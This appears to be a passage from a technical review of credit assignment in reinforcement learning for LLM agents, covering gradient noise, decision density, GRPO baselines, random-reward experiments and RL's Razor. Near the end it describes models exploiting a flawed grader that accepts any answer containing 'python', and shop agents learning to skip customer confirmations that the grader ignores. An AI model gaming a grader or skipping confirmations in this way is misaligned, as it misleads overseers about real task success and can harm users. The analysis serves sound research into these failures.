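The noise term doesn't depend on when the agent makes the choice. The same final score multiplies the gradient at turn 1 and at turn 19, so the updates for two equally balanced choices are equally noisy and differ mainly in Δ. Other differences between turns do affect the noise somewhat. A turn adds little noise if the agent is nearly certain of its response, and a long stretch of reasoning adds more than a short tool call. Jiang and colleagues also point out that very unlikely tokens produce very large gradients.

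They also warn that the variance of returns can grow exponentially with the number of turns. That can't happen with a pass/fail score, whose variance is never more than 0.25. In a long pass/fail episode, an early choice becomes hard to learn because its effect on the score shrinks while the noise in the score stays about the same.

In *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this noise in 1,000 recorded episodes from each of two benchmarks, a simulated web shop and a text-based household game. Some decisions that occurred more than once got positive credit from GiGPO in one episode and negative credit in another. GiGPO compares actions from the same state, but this didn't prevent the inconsistency because the estimate for each action still came from one continuation.

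### How many episodes it takes to detect an effect

Suppose the trainer collects *n* episodes that open with a question and *n* that open with a guess. Each group's observed pass rate has a variance of about *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*, so the difference between them has a variance of 2*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference. Setting Δ equal to two standard errors gives

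$$n = \frac{8\,m(1-m)}{\Delta^2}$$

At this point, the signal-to-noise ratio above also reaches 2 for an agent that chooses evenly, so the observed difference would have the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. For the lamp, with a pass rate of 60% and Δ = 0.2, *n* is 48.

The table uses a pass rate of 50%. The last three effects come from the stock-list example with 0, 20 and 40 turns before the score. The last column gives the chance that one update from 200 episodes pushes the choice in the right direction, assuming the choice comes up in every episode.

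| Decision effect | Episodes needed per option | Chance that one update pushes the right way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 8 | over 99% |
| 0.061 | about 540 | about 80% |
| 0.0074 | about 37,000 | about 54% |

Training applies every update, whether or not the result behind it is statistically clear, so progress depends on the errors cancelling over many steps. With an effect of 0.0074, nearly half the steps move the choice in the wrong direction, and the small net improvement takes a very long time to exceed the random drift.

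Training runs are often too short to detect small effects. Ma and colleagues trained their agents on AppWorld for 50 steps, with 25 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 10,000 episodes. Detecting an effect of 0.061 takes about 1,080 episodes across both options, so a run of this size could detect it if the same choice arose in every episode. An effect of 0.0074 would take about 73,000 episodes, or more than seven such runs. There were 90 training tasks, so each task got about 111 attempts on average. For a decision specific to one task, that is enough to detect an effect of about 0.19 if the agent tries both options equally often. If the agent strongly favors one option, the effect must be considerably larger to be detected.

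If an agent rarely chooses an option, most episodes provide no evidence about it. An agent that asks about the lamp 1% of the time needs about 2,500 episodes to reach a ratio of 2, compared with about 100 for one that asks half the time. Only about 25 of those 2,500 episodes would open with a question.

*T1* (2026), which trained agents to work in a computer terminal, reports that group-based training also forces a tradeoff between group size and task diversity when the number of episodes is fixed. Two hundred episodes could cover 200 different tasks if a critic supplied the baseline, but they cover only 25 in groups of eight. Each group must also wait for its slowest episode, and some episodes of terminal tasks are very long.

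### Pooling evidence across tasks

A disposition can be easier to learn than a single decision because evidence about it comes from many tasks. If asking about unclear requests raises the pass rate by 0.061 on all 90 tasks, then all 10,000 episodes provide evidence about the same tendency. The 111 attempts at any one task would provide almost none. Combining evidence across tasks works to the extent that the same change to the weights makes asking more likely in all of them.

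The effect also needs to have the same sign across tasks. Suppose asking raises the pass rate by 0.10 on 60% of tasks and lowers it by 0.10 on the other 40%, where the simulated customer gets impatient. The average effect is 0.02. At a pass rate of 50%, detecting an effect of 0.10 takes 200 episodes per option, but detecting 0.02 takes 5,000. The agent would also learn to ask more often on the tasks where asking hurts. It could learn to treat the two kinds of task differently, but then it would have fewer episodes of each kind to learn from.

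### Noise from the other turns

The noise discussed so far comes from the agent's choice at turn 1 and the final score. But a language model uses the same weights at every turn, so the updates for a stock lookup at turn 9 can also change how likely the agent is to ask at turn 1. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) write each episode's contribution as a single number, its advantage, multiplied by the sum of all its log-probability gradients, so the noise from every turn goes into the same update.

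Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, estimate how this noise builds up. If *u<sub>t</sub>* is the log-probability gradient at turn *t* and *b* is the baseline, the covariance of the update over *H* turns is roughly

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{H}u_t\Big] \approx H\,\mathrm{Var}(R-b)\,\Sigma_u$$

where Σ<sub>u</sub> is the covariance of the gradient at a typical turn. The total variance thus grows about linearly with the number of turns. The estimate assumes that the score depends only weakly on any one action, that gradients at different turns are uncorrelated, and that turns have similar covariances. The second assumption holds exactly when the agent samples from the model being updated, because the expected log-probability gradient at each turn is zero whatever happened earlier. The third is only a rough approximation, since turns vary in length and uncertainty.

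Zheng and colleagues tested this in practice on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. They compared reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy, which perturbs the model's weights once per episode, so noise doesn't accumulate over turns. The two were competitive on the shorter puzzles, but at 15 moves the evolution strategy's solve rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the best GRPO run. This fits the prediction, but they acknowledge that puzzles with more blanks are also harder, so the gap may have other causes.

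### Why routine turns make it worse

Pernot and Retault call a turn *critical* if it isn't routine. They require every action in a routine turn to lead to the same distribution of final scores. Equal averages aren't enough because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so two actions with the same average score can still get different average weights. With pass/fail scores, equal pass rates meet this requirement.

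Routine turns have no expected gradient because every action at such a turn leads to the same distribution of scores. If the other episodes in the group are held fixed, the average weight Â is therefore the same after each action. In the expected gradient, this average multiplies a sum that is always zero, just as a baseline does.

But a single episode's contribution isn't zero. In any group with both passes and fails, GRPO's weights have a mean square of exactly 1, so a pointless stock lookup gets full-size pushes that cancel only over many episodes. A method that used each turn's exact advantage would multiply the lookup's gradient by zero every time.

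Now keep the critical turns fixed and add routine ones. With exact advantages, neither the signal nor the noise changes. With one score for the whole episode, the signal stays about the same but the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, *T*. The ratio between the two methods' signal-to-noise ratios therefore grows as √*T*. Since the *decision density*, ρ, is the fraction of turns that are critical, this gives

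$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{episode}}} \propto \rho^{-1/2}$$

Cutting the decision density to a quarter doubles the advantage of turn-level credit over episode-level credit. If turn 1 is the only critical turn in a 21-turn lamp conversation, and all turns affect the same weights equally, the routine turns raise the variance about 21-fold, so training needs about 21 times as many episodes. A 100-turn task in which every turn matters does not have this problem, so on this account episode-level credit is at a disadvantage because of routine turns, not length itself.

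Pernot and Retault treat the law as an upper limit on the advantage, because the agent may act almost deterministically on routine turns, which then add little noise, and because errors in a learned critic put noise back into those turns. If the critic's errors average out to zero and add variance σ² per turn, the advantage is proportional to 1/√(ρ + σ²), so it barely grows as ρ shrinks once ρ is much smaller than σ². The formula doesn't cover systematic errors, which could push the model in the wrong direction.

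Whether a turn is routine also depends on the agent. If an agent never asks about the lamp and all its ways of guessing work equally well, turn 1 is routine for it even though asking would help. A low measured decision density can therefore mean that the task has few important choices or that the agent doesn't try the important alternatives.

### The Diluted Doors test

To test the law, Pernot and Retault built an environment called Diluted Doors. An agent goes through four critical turns, each with four doors, only one of which is correct. Between 0 and 50 routine turns follow each critical turn, each offering four paths that don't affect the reward. At the end, the agent receives a reward equal to the fraction of critical turns in which it chose the correct door. The policy was a small transformer with about 30,000 weights.

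They first measured gradients before any training, using the exact value of every state for the turn-level method. Across the range of decision densities, the gain in signal-to-noise ratio over episode-level credit followed a power law with a fitted exponent of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5. At a density of ρ = 1/51, the ratio for turn-level credit was 17.4 times as high as for episode-level credit. With no routine turns at all, it was still 2.3 times as high, because exact advantages also remove noise from critical turns. Routine turns therefore account for the remaining factor of about 7.6, which is close to √51 ≈ 7.1.

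The savings in training were much smaller. With no routine turns, both methods reached an average reward of 0.9 in about 77 steps. At ρ = 1/51, episode-level credit took about 225 steps and turn-level credit about 102, roughly half as many. Turn-level credit saved updates but not simulated episodes, because the experimenters ran eight fresh continuations from each state the agent visited to estimate its value.

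The saving was smaller partly because these value estimates were noisier than the exact values in the first experiment, and partly because raising the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) has diminishing returns. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) uses a standard bound on the expected improvement from one gradient step. With the best step size, a noisy gradient is guaranteed a fraction SNR²/(1 + SNR²) of the improvement guaranteed by a noiseless one. Raising the SNR from 1 to 17.4 only doubles this fraction, from 50% to 99.7%, while the same proportional increase from 0.1 to 1.74 raises it from 1% to 75%. Turn-level credit should therefore help most when the episode-level signal is very weak.

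Diluted Doors supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on language-model agents, and they note that nobody has measured ρ for such systems. The environment is deterministic, so all the luck comes from the agent's own choices, not from faulty tools or unpredictable users. The first door matters as much as the last, and a wrong choice doesn't affect later ones. The experiment therefore shows how routine turns hide critical ones, but not whether early critical turns are harder to learn than late ones.

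### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Motwani and colleagues analyse a task that is a chain of *h* steps, where the agent gets a reward only if every step is correct. Let *q<sub>j</sub>* be the chance of getting step *j* right after getting all the earlier ones right. The chance of completing the whole chain is

$$s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h$$

They find that for every step, early or late, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to *N s<sub>h</sub>*, the number of episodes times the success rate for the whole chain. (They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the square of the one used here.)

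A step's position matters so little because two effects cancel. If an agent needs ten correct steps for a reward and gets each one right half the time, it faces step 1 in every episode, but getting that step right raises its chance of a reward only from zero to 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, because the other nine steps must also be right. The agent reaches step 10 without a mistake in only about 0.2% of episodes, but getting that step right then guarantees the reward. Later steps therefore have a larger effect on the reward when the agent reaches them without a mistake, but this happens proportionally less often.

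The cancellation is exact only in the average gradient. For a chain of 20 steps, each with a 90% success rate, the exact formula gives the last step a signal-to-noise ratio about 1.5 times that of the first. The difference is small compared with the stock-list example, where 20 turns reduced the effect of the first choice about eightfold. Later events in that example could undo a good or bad start, but an early error in the chain always makes the whole chain fail.

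The more serious problem is that all the steps lose their signal together. The ten-step chain above succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes, and a 20-step version about once in a million. The number of episodes needed for a useful update therefore grows exponentially with the chain's length. Every step is critical, so the chain's decision density is 1. A high decision density means routine turns add little noise, but it doesn't guarantee enough successes to learn from.

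Motwani and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of school mathematics problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Its accuracy on chains of five was 3.6% before training, 1.5% after training only on chains of five, and 9.8% after training in stages from one problem to five with the same compute. This agrees with the theory, although the model's accuracy on a chain isn't simply the product of its accuracies on the individual problems. It solved 83% of single problems, which would imply 69% of pairs if errors were independent, but it solved only 35%. The experiment also used single written responses, with no tools or users.

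### The baseline at the first turn

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces GRPO's difficulty with long tasks to its baseline. The group's mean reward estimates the expected outcome from the starting situation, but the agent's prospects change as the episode goes on. By turn 15, one agent may have the correct lamp and another the wrong order number, and the trainer still compares both with the same average. This mismatch does not explain why the first decision is hard to learn, because that is the only decision for which the baseline is right. All episodes in a group begin with the same prompt, so the group compares different first responses to an identical situation.

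Jiang and colleagues give the cost of this mismatch. If *b*\* is the best baseline for a situation and the trainer uses *b* instead, the variance of the gradient increases by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

In the lamp example, the group's baseline averages 0.60. Suppose that by turn 18 an agent has everything right and will pass with probability 0.95. The mean square of the reward minus the baseline is then 0.17, which is 3.6 times the 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05) that a baseline of 0.95 would give. For an agent whose chance of passing has fallen to 0.05, the group's baseline gives 0.35, while using no baseline would give 0.05. In the search task, this gap between the group's baseline and the agent's current chance of passing could grow with the number of turns.

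These numbers are based on the assumption, also made by Jiang and colleagues, that the expected outcome is the best baseline. That is a good approximation if the size of the gradient is only weakly related to the score. It fails in the 20-step chain, where the agent rarely makes mistakes but each mistake produces a much larger gradient than a correct step.

A mismatched baseline adds noise but doesn't change the expected gradient. Ma and colleagues explain that the average score of the other episodes is a valid baseline at every turn because it doesn't depend on the action the agent takes there. For tasks with rewards along the way, Mishra and colleagues describe a bias that grows with the number of turns, but this bias is in the estimated advantage, which includes rewards the agent has already received. Those rewards don't depend on the current action either, so their contribution to the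 gradient averages to zero.

A better baseline therefore reduces variance much more at late turns than at early ones. Averaged over all the situations an agent might be in, the reward minus the group's baseline has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*) at every turn, or 0.24 for the lamp. Near the end, most of that variance comes from what has already happened, and a baseline suited to the current situation would remove that part. At turn 1 nothing has happened yet, so such a baseline would not reduce the variance.

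Even for later turns, a closer match leaves fewer turns to average. Ma and colleagues grouped turns by which task checks had already passed and subtracted each group's average. This did no better than using one average for all turns of a task, at any of their three model sizes. They suggest that an average over only a few turns is itself noisy, and that two situations with the same checks passed can still call for different decisions.

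For the first decision, the remaining noise comes entirely from what happens afterwards, including the agent's own later choices. Reducing it requires sampling more continuations from the same first response or having a good estimate of their average outcome.

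## What happens to a decision that receives no usable signal

If outcome training provides no signal about a decision, the simplest form of the policy gradient leaves the decision's probabilities unchanged on average. But a single training run can move them far from their starting values by chance, and some common parts of training algorithms can move them in a consistent direction.

### A choice that doesn't affect the score

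Suppose that at turn 1 the shop's agent either greets the customer by name or doesn't, and that the greeting has no effect on the result. Let *p* be the probability of using the name and *z* its log-odds. After an episode with reward *R* and baseline *b*, a plain gradient step with learning rate α changes the log-odds by

$$\delta z = \alpha\,(R-b)\,(x-p)$$

where *x* is 1 if the agent used the name and 0 if it didn't. The reward is independent of *x*, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. As before, *x* − *p* has mean zero and variance *p*(1 − *p*), so

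$$\mathbb{E}[\delta z] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\delta z] = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big]\,p(1-p)$$

The log-odds therefore follow a random walk with no preferred direction. The steps are largest when the agent is undecided and tiny when it is nearly certain. In GRPO, the weights in a group sum to zero, so if the agent makes the same early choice in all eight episodes, their first updates to that choice cancel exactly.

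The table shows how far the walk typically goes in 400 updates if each step has a standard deviation of 0.1√(*p*(1 − *p*)). That step size is arbitrary, and the calculation treats *p*(1 − *p*) as constant.

| Starting probability | Typical change in log-odds | Typical range after 400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.0 | 27% to 73% |
| 10% | ±0.6 | 6% to 17% |
| 1% | ±0.2 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 0.1% | ±0.06 | 0.09% to 0.11% |

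The assumption of unchanged probabilities is thus nearly right for choices the starting model almost always makes the same way, but wrong for choices it often makes differently. If ten developers ran the same training with different random seeds, about half would get an agent that uses the name more often than before, and the rest would get one that uses it less often. Each developer would see only one result and might think the reward had caused it.

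A walk that is symmetric in log-odds isn't symmetric in probability. From 95%, a step of 1 in log-odds leads to either 98.1% or 87.5%, which average 92.8%. A rare option therefore becomes slightly more common on average across many runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a related result about entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over its options. For a two-way choice under random rewards and no clipping (explained below), entropy falls on average when the likelier option has a probability below 82.4%, and rises when it is above that. Fairly even choices therefore tend to become more lopsided, and very lopsided ones tend to become slightly more even.

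### What real training algorithms add

The Adam optimizer divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. If a weight affected only the greeting, this division would cancel the factor √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the log-odds of a near-certain choice would drift randomly as fast as those of an undecided one. In a language model, the same weights also affect many other choices, so most of the factor's damping effect probably remains.

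An optimizer can also turn skewed noise into a consistent drift. An extreme example is an optimizer that keeps only the sign of the gradient and updates after every episode. If 90% of episodes pass, most updates favor the option the agent just chose, which is usually the one it already prefers, whereas if 10% pass, most updates go against that option. Averaging hundreds of episodes per update makes the noise nearly symmetric and should remove most of this effect.

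Rounding can erase small weight updates. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that many reinforcement-learning updates were too small to register in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. The same training in a more precise format changed weights throughout the model but gave identical performance.

Dividing scores by the group's standard deviation can magnify noise, though it doesn't give the random walk a direction, because the weights still average to zero. If eight episodes score between 0.50 and 0.51 because of random variation in a judge, the division makes these differences as large as the difference between a pass and a fail.

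*Clipping* limits how far one batch of episodes can move the model. Trainers often make several updates from the same batch, and for each token they track the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model produced it. With the usual settings, a positive weight has no further effect once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative weight has none once it falls below 0.8. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) shows that clipping gives random rewards a nonzero average effect. Only negative weights have an effect above 1.2 and only positive weights below 0.8, so the average update lowers the token's probability in the first case and raises it in the second.

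The upper limit restrains the growth of rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach it because the limit would be 1.02. The lower limit also keeps rare tokens from falling too fast, so the net direction depends on which limit applies more often.

Many algorithms also subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a two-way choice with starting log-odds *z*₀, the expected gradient becomes

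$$p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta - \beta\,(z - z_0)\big]$$

If Δ is zero, the penalty always pulls the choice back toward its starting probability. Otherwise the log-odds settle at *z*₀ + Δ/β. With β = 0.05 and raw rewards, a decision effect of 0.2 can raise the log-odds by 4, which takes an option from 1% to 36%. An effect of 0.0074 can raise them by only 0.15, which takes an option from 50% to 54%. The penalty therefore limits drift, but it also limits how much the agent can learn from small real effects. The experiments below by Shao, Chen, Shenfeld and their colleagues used no such penalty, so it can't explain what their models retained.

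### Training with random rewards

In the closest experiment to a decision without a signal, Shao and colleagues replaced the reward with a coin flip while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 49.4% by 21.4 percentage points. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

Training on random rewards changed how often the model wrote code, as well as its score. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 35% of the time when it used only words. After training, the share of answers with code was 95.6%. The log-odds of writing code rose by about 2.5, although the rewards contained no information about code and the calculation above predicts an average change of zero.

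These were single answers, with no tools or users. But the choice between code and words shapes much of the rest of the answer, just as an early decision shapes much of an agent's episode.

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly improved little or got worse. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so more code would not have helped. Several other models never wrote code.

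Qwen could achieve some of its gain without training, since its accuracy rose to 64.4% when the experimenters made it begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the random-reward result in a critique of such claims, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems newer than any of the models.

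### Why random rewards raised scores

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping, and their 2026 revision states this more firmly than the original did. Without clipping, they saw no robust improvement; results varied between seeds, and some runs improved by chance. However, two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those runs had less opportunity to change.

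Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and rejected this explanation. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped part of the training objective. This doesn't settle the question, because the unclipped part averages to zero and the clipped part may not. Updates in a constant direction add up in proportion to the number of episodes, while noise grows with the square root, so a 17-fold gap could close within about 300 episodes. Their training runs are stronger evidence, since accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping did lower entropy, which made the model more confident in what it already tended to do.

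Contamination may also explain the gains. If the test problems were in the pretraining data, random updates might bring out memorized solutions. Other researchers have found MATH-500 problems in the training data of Qwen's mathematics models, and the weak results on AIME 2025 fit this account. Chen and colleagues also saw gains in a Llama model distilled from a stronger model, but they note that both the base model and the teacher showed contamination. In a cleaner test, Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) found gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves, so leaked test answers can't be the whole explanation.

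Chen and colleagues propose that the effect of random rewards depends mostly on model strength, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. They define the damage from random rewards as the credit that correct answers lose compared with true rewards. In a group of 16 answers, the damage averages 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But true rewards would have given the correct answers the same amounts in total, so random rewards remove all of that credit on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The proposal may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

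Mao and colleagues tested the role of the starting model more directly. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of the answers | Mean gain, earlier version | Mean gain, later version |
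|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Both versions had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference between them. Results also varied widely across runs. On the earlier version's answers, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain across runs was 4.5 points.

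When accuracy starts at 13.5%, it can rise on average even if training doesn't consistently push it up, because it has far more room to rise than to fall. If half the runs moved up by 2 in log-odds and half moved down by 2, average accuracy would be 28%, a gain of 14 points. This can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started near 50%, where equal moves up and down produce no average gain.

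Mao and colleagues propose training a model with random rewards to test what it could learn to do, since random rewards can't teach it the answers. Early in OLMo-2's pretraining, even true rewards barely helped. Later versions improved with true rewards but little with random ones, and versions from the final, more selective stage made large gains in some random-reward runs. A version's accuracy before this training was a poor guide to how much it could improve, as two versions that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards.

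The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, one version's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23%.

The mechanism is still in dispute, and there may be more than one. But random rewards favor no answer over another, so any consistent shift in these results must come from the starting model, the prompts or the training algorithm.

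### Rewards that are wrong in a consistent way

A consistent grading error, unlike a coin flip, gives the model something to learn. Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were supposed to be wrong, and accuracy still rose by 24.1 points. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those keys and removed 16.4% of the data because the answers were right, so the gain is not clear evidence that wrong rewards do little harm.

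The remaining 12,769 problems had keys that were actually wrong, all taken from the same model's mistakes, so training on them rewarded the model for errors it already favored. It then scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, about the same as when any answer in the right format earned a reward. Yet its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, and its entropy was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

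The formula *p*(1 − *p*)Δ helps explain the high reward. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 30% of the time and only that answer earns a reward, the expected gradient towards it is 0.21. If the answer key is correct and the model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, the expected gradient towards that answer is 0.01. So training can reinforce a common error about 20 times as fast as it reinforces a rare correct answer.

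Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as the answer key, and accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the starting model's. A random key differs from a coin flip for each answer because the key for each problem stays fixed. If the key is 617, only 617 earns a reward, every time the problem comes up.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of grading errors in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one set of arithmetic tasks they describe, a grader wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the grader made this error only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The harm depended on the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the starting model produced the trigger. For a rare trigger, this product is almost the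 same as *p*(1 − *p*)Δ.

A shop agent could learn the bad habit of skipping confirmations in the same way. If its grader doesn't check for them, as in τ-bench, and confirming uses up turns or sometimes leads to a failed episode, an agent that already skips them fairly often will learn to skip them more.

### RL's Razor

*On-policy* training, such as GRPO, uses outputs that the current model has just produced. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that when many policies solve a new task equally well, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, a principle they call RL's Razor.

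Shenfeld and colleagues begin their argument by filtering the episodes that the starting model might produce, keeping only those that pass. Among all distributions in which every episode passes, the filtered one is the closest to the starting model in KL divergence. Filtering divides the probability of each passing episode by the overall pass rate, so the ratios between passing episodes stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues then treat policy-gradient training as repeated filtering, with the model fitted to the result each time. They prove that under idealized conditions this converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass and that the model can represent.

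Behaviour that doesn't affect the score should therefore persist. If the agent greets customers by name in 80% of all episodes, and the greeting is unrelated to passing, it also does so in 80% of the passing episodes, so the filter leaves the rate at 80%. But if the starting model tends to use names in the same episodes in which it works carefully, the filter raises the rate, even though the greeting doesn't help the agent pass.

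Unlike this filter, plain gradient steps can change the ratio between openings that work equally well. Suppose an agent has two openings that always pass, which it uses 40% and 10% of the time, and one that always fails, which it uses 50% of the time. The filter would leave the two good openings at 80% and 20%, still a ratio of 4 to 1. Under exact gradient steps on the logits, each good opening's logit grows in proportion to its own probability, so the ratio grows too, reaching about 14 to 1 by the time 95% of episodes pass.

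Training has then amplified one of two equally good options, even without noise or clipping. This doesn't happen if the agent first chooses between good and bad openings and then picks a version of the good one. Neither version has an advantage at that second step, so the expected update is zero. In a language model, the order in which the tokens diverge determines which case applies.

Experiments support the general tendency of reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards left its scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy on the new tasks lowered them. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting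 among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification task.

Two other training methods help show which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on both correct and wrong answers, all from outside sources, forgot roughly as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The source of the data therefore mattered more than the use of wrong answers.

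*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when it used fresh outputs from the current model at every epoch, but using only the starting model's outputs was not enough.

Both sets of results are about knowledge and skills more than dispositions such as asking before a risky step. A small KL divergence is also compatible with a large change in a single disposition. Under random rewards, for example, Qwen's use of code rose from 65% to 95.6%. Treated as a two-way choice, that change is a divergence of only 0.28 nats (natural-logarithm units of information), which would be easy to miss in the total for a response of several hundred tokens.

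### Persistence, drift or amplification

A decision that gets no usable signal can persist, drift or become more extreme. A developer can tell these outcomes apart by repeating training with different seeds.

| Outcome | Conditions that favor it | Pattern across repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The starting model is nearly certain, updates are few or small, or a penalty holds the model near its start | All runs end close to the starting rate |
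| Drift | The choice is open, scores are noisy, training is long and there is no penalty | Runs end on both sides of the starting rate |
| Amplification | Clipping or the optimizer favors common options, the option is the commonest of several good ones, it tends to accompany success, or the grader wrongly rewards it | Most runs move the same way, usually towards what was already common |

More than one of these outcomes can occur in the same run. An agent might still check the order number first almost every time, drift in how it greets customers, and become even more likely to guess which lamp a customer means.

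A change that is consistent across seeds could come from the real reward or from the training algorithm. To tell which, the developer could train a few more copies with coin-flip rewards and otherwise identical settings. If guessing increases just as much in those copies, the real reward probably didn't cause the increase.

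## Where in an episode trained agents differ from their starting models

If outcome training gets a clear signal about some decisions and almost none about others, it should improve some turns more than others. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this for GRPO. They stopped episodes partway through, gave the same situation to the model before and after training, and graded what each version did next. The trained agents recovered from errors much better than the starting models, but did no better on ordinary steps.

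They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, running 16 episodes per task in each group. The main experiments used four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Maximum turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | Submits a program, sees the test results and revises it | 10 |
| FrozenLake | Crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes | 70 |
| BFCL | Calls tools to carry out a user's requests | 24 |
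| InterCode-SQL | Writes database queries and revises them | 10 |

### The same situation before and after training

Only two of these tasks allow reliable grading of a single step. On DeepCoder-MT, the grade is the share of unit tests that the submitted program passes. On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues calculated exactly how well each move would turn out if the agent played perfectly from then on. They took half the situations from the starting model's episodes and half from the trained model's. In each situation, each 4-billion-parameter model produced 16 actions, and the model with the higher average grade won the comparison.

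They then repeated the comparison just after introducing an error. On FrozenLake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model edited the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose better, all situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
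| Starting model's success rate after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success rate after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Zhu and colleagues call these artificial errors proxies, but they found a similar pattern with errors that agents made themselves. They cut off 191 BFCL episodes after a failed tool call and let each model take one more action. The trained model corrected the call 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

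They also sorted the situations by turn. The trained model did slightly worse early in an episode and better later. But late turns and errors overlap. An agent still revising its program at turn 8 of DeepCoder-MT has usually failed several times, so the trained model's advantage at late turns may just be its advantage after errors. Comparing late turns in episodes that are going well with early turns that follow an error would separate the two effects.

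Step quality declined gradually. At each checkpoint of a DeepCoder-MT run, Zhu and colleagues graded eight actions in each of 512 fixed situations. Over the run, the average episode reward rose by 0.331 while the average step reward fell by 0.097. FrozenLake showed the same tendency. All 512 situations came from the starting model's episodes, so this test measures how well the trained model continues another model's work, which may exaggerate the decline.

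### How outcome training teaches recovery

Two features of error recovery make it easy to learn from a final score. The first is that the agent's choice can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's first program fails. If the agent reads the test results and fixes the bug, it passes 60% of the time, and if it resubmits nearly the same program, it passes 10% of the time. The decision effect is 0.5, so even a small group of episodes can show which choice is better. The second is that failed tests come up in many tasks, so training can combine evidence from all of them. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure decision effects, but this explanation fits their results.

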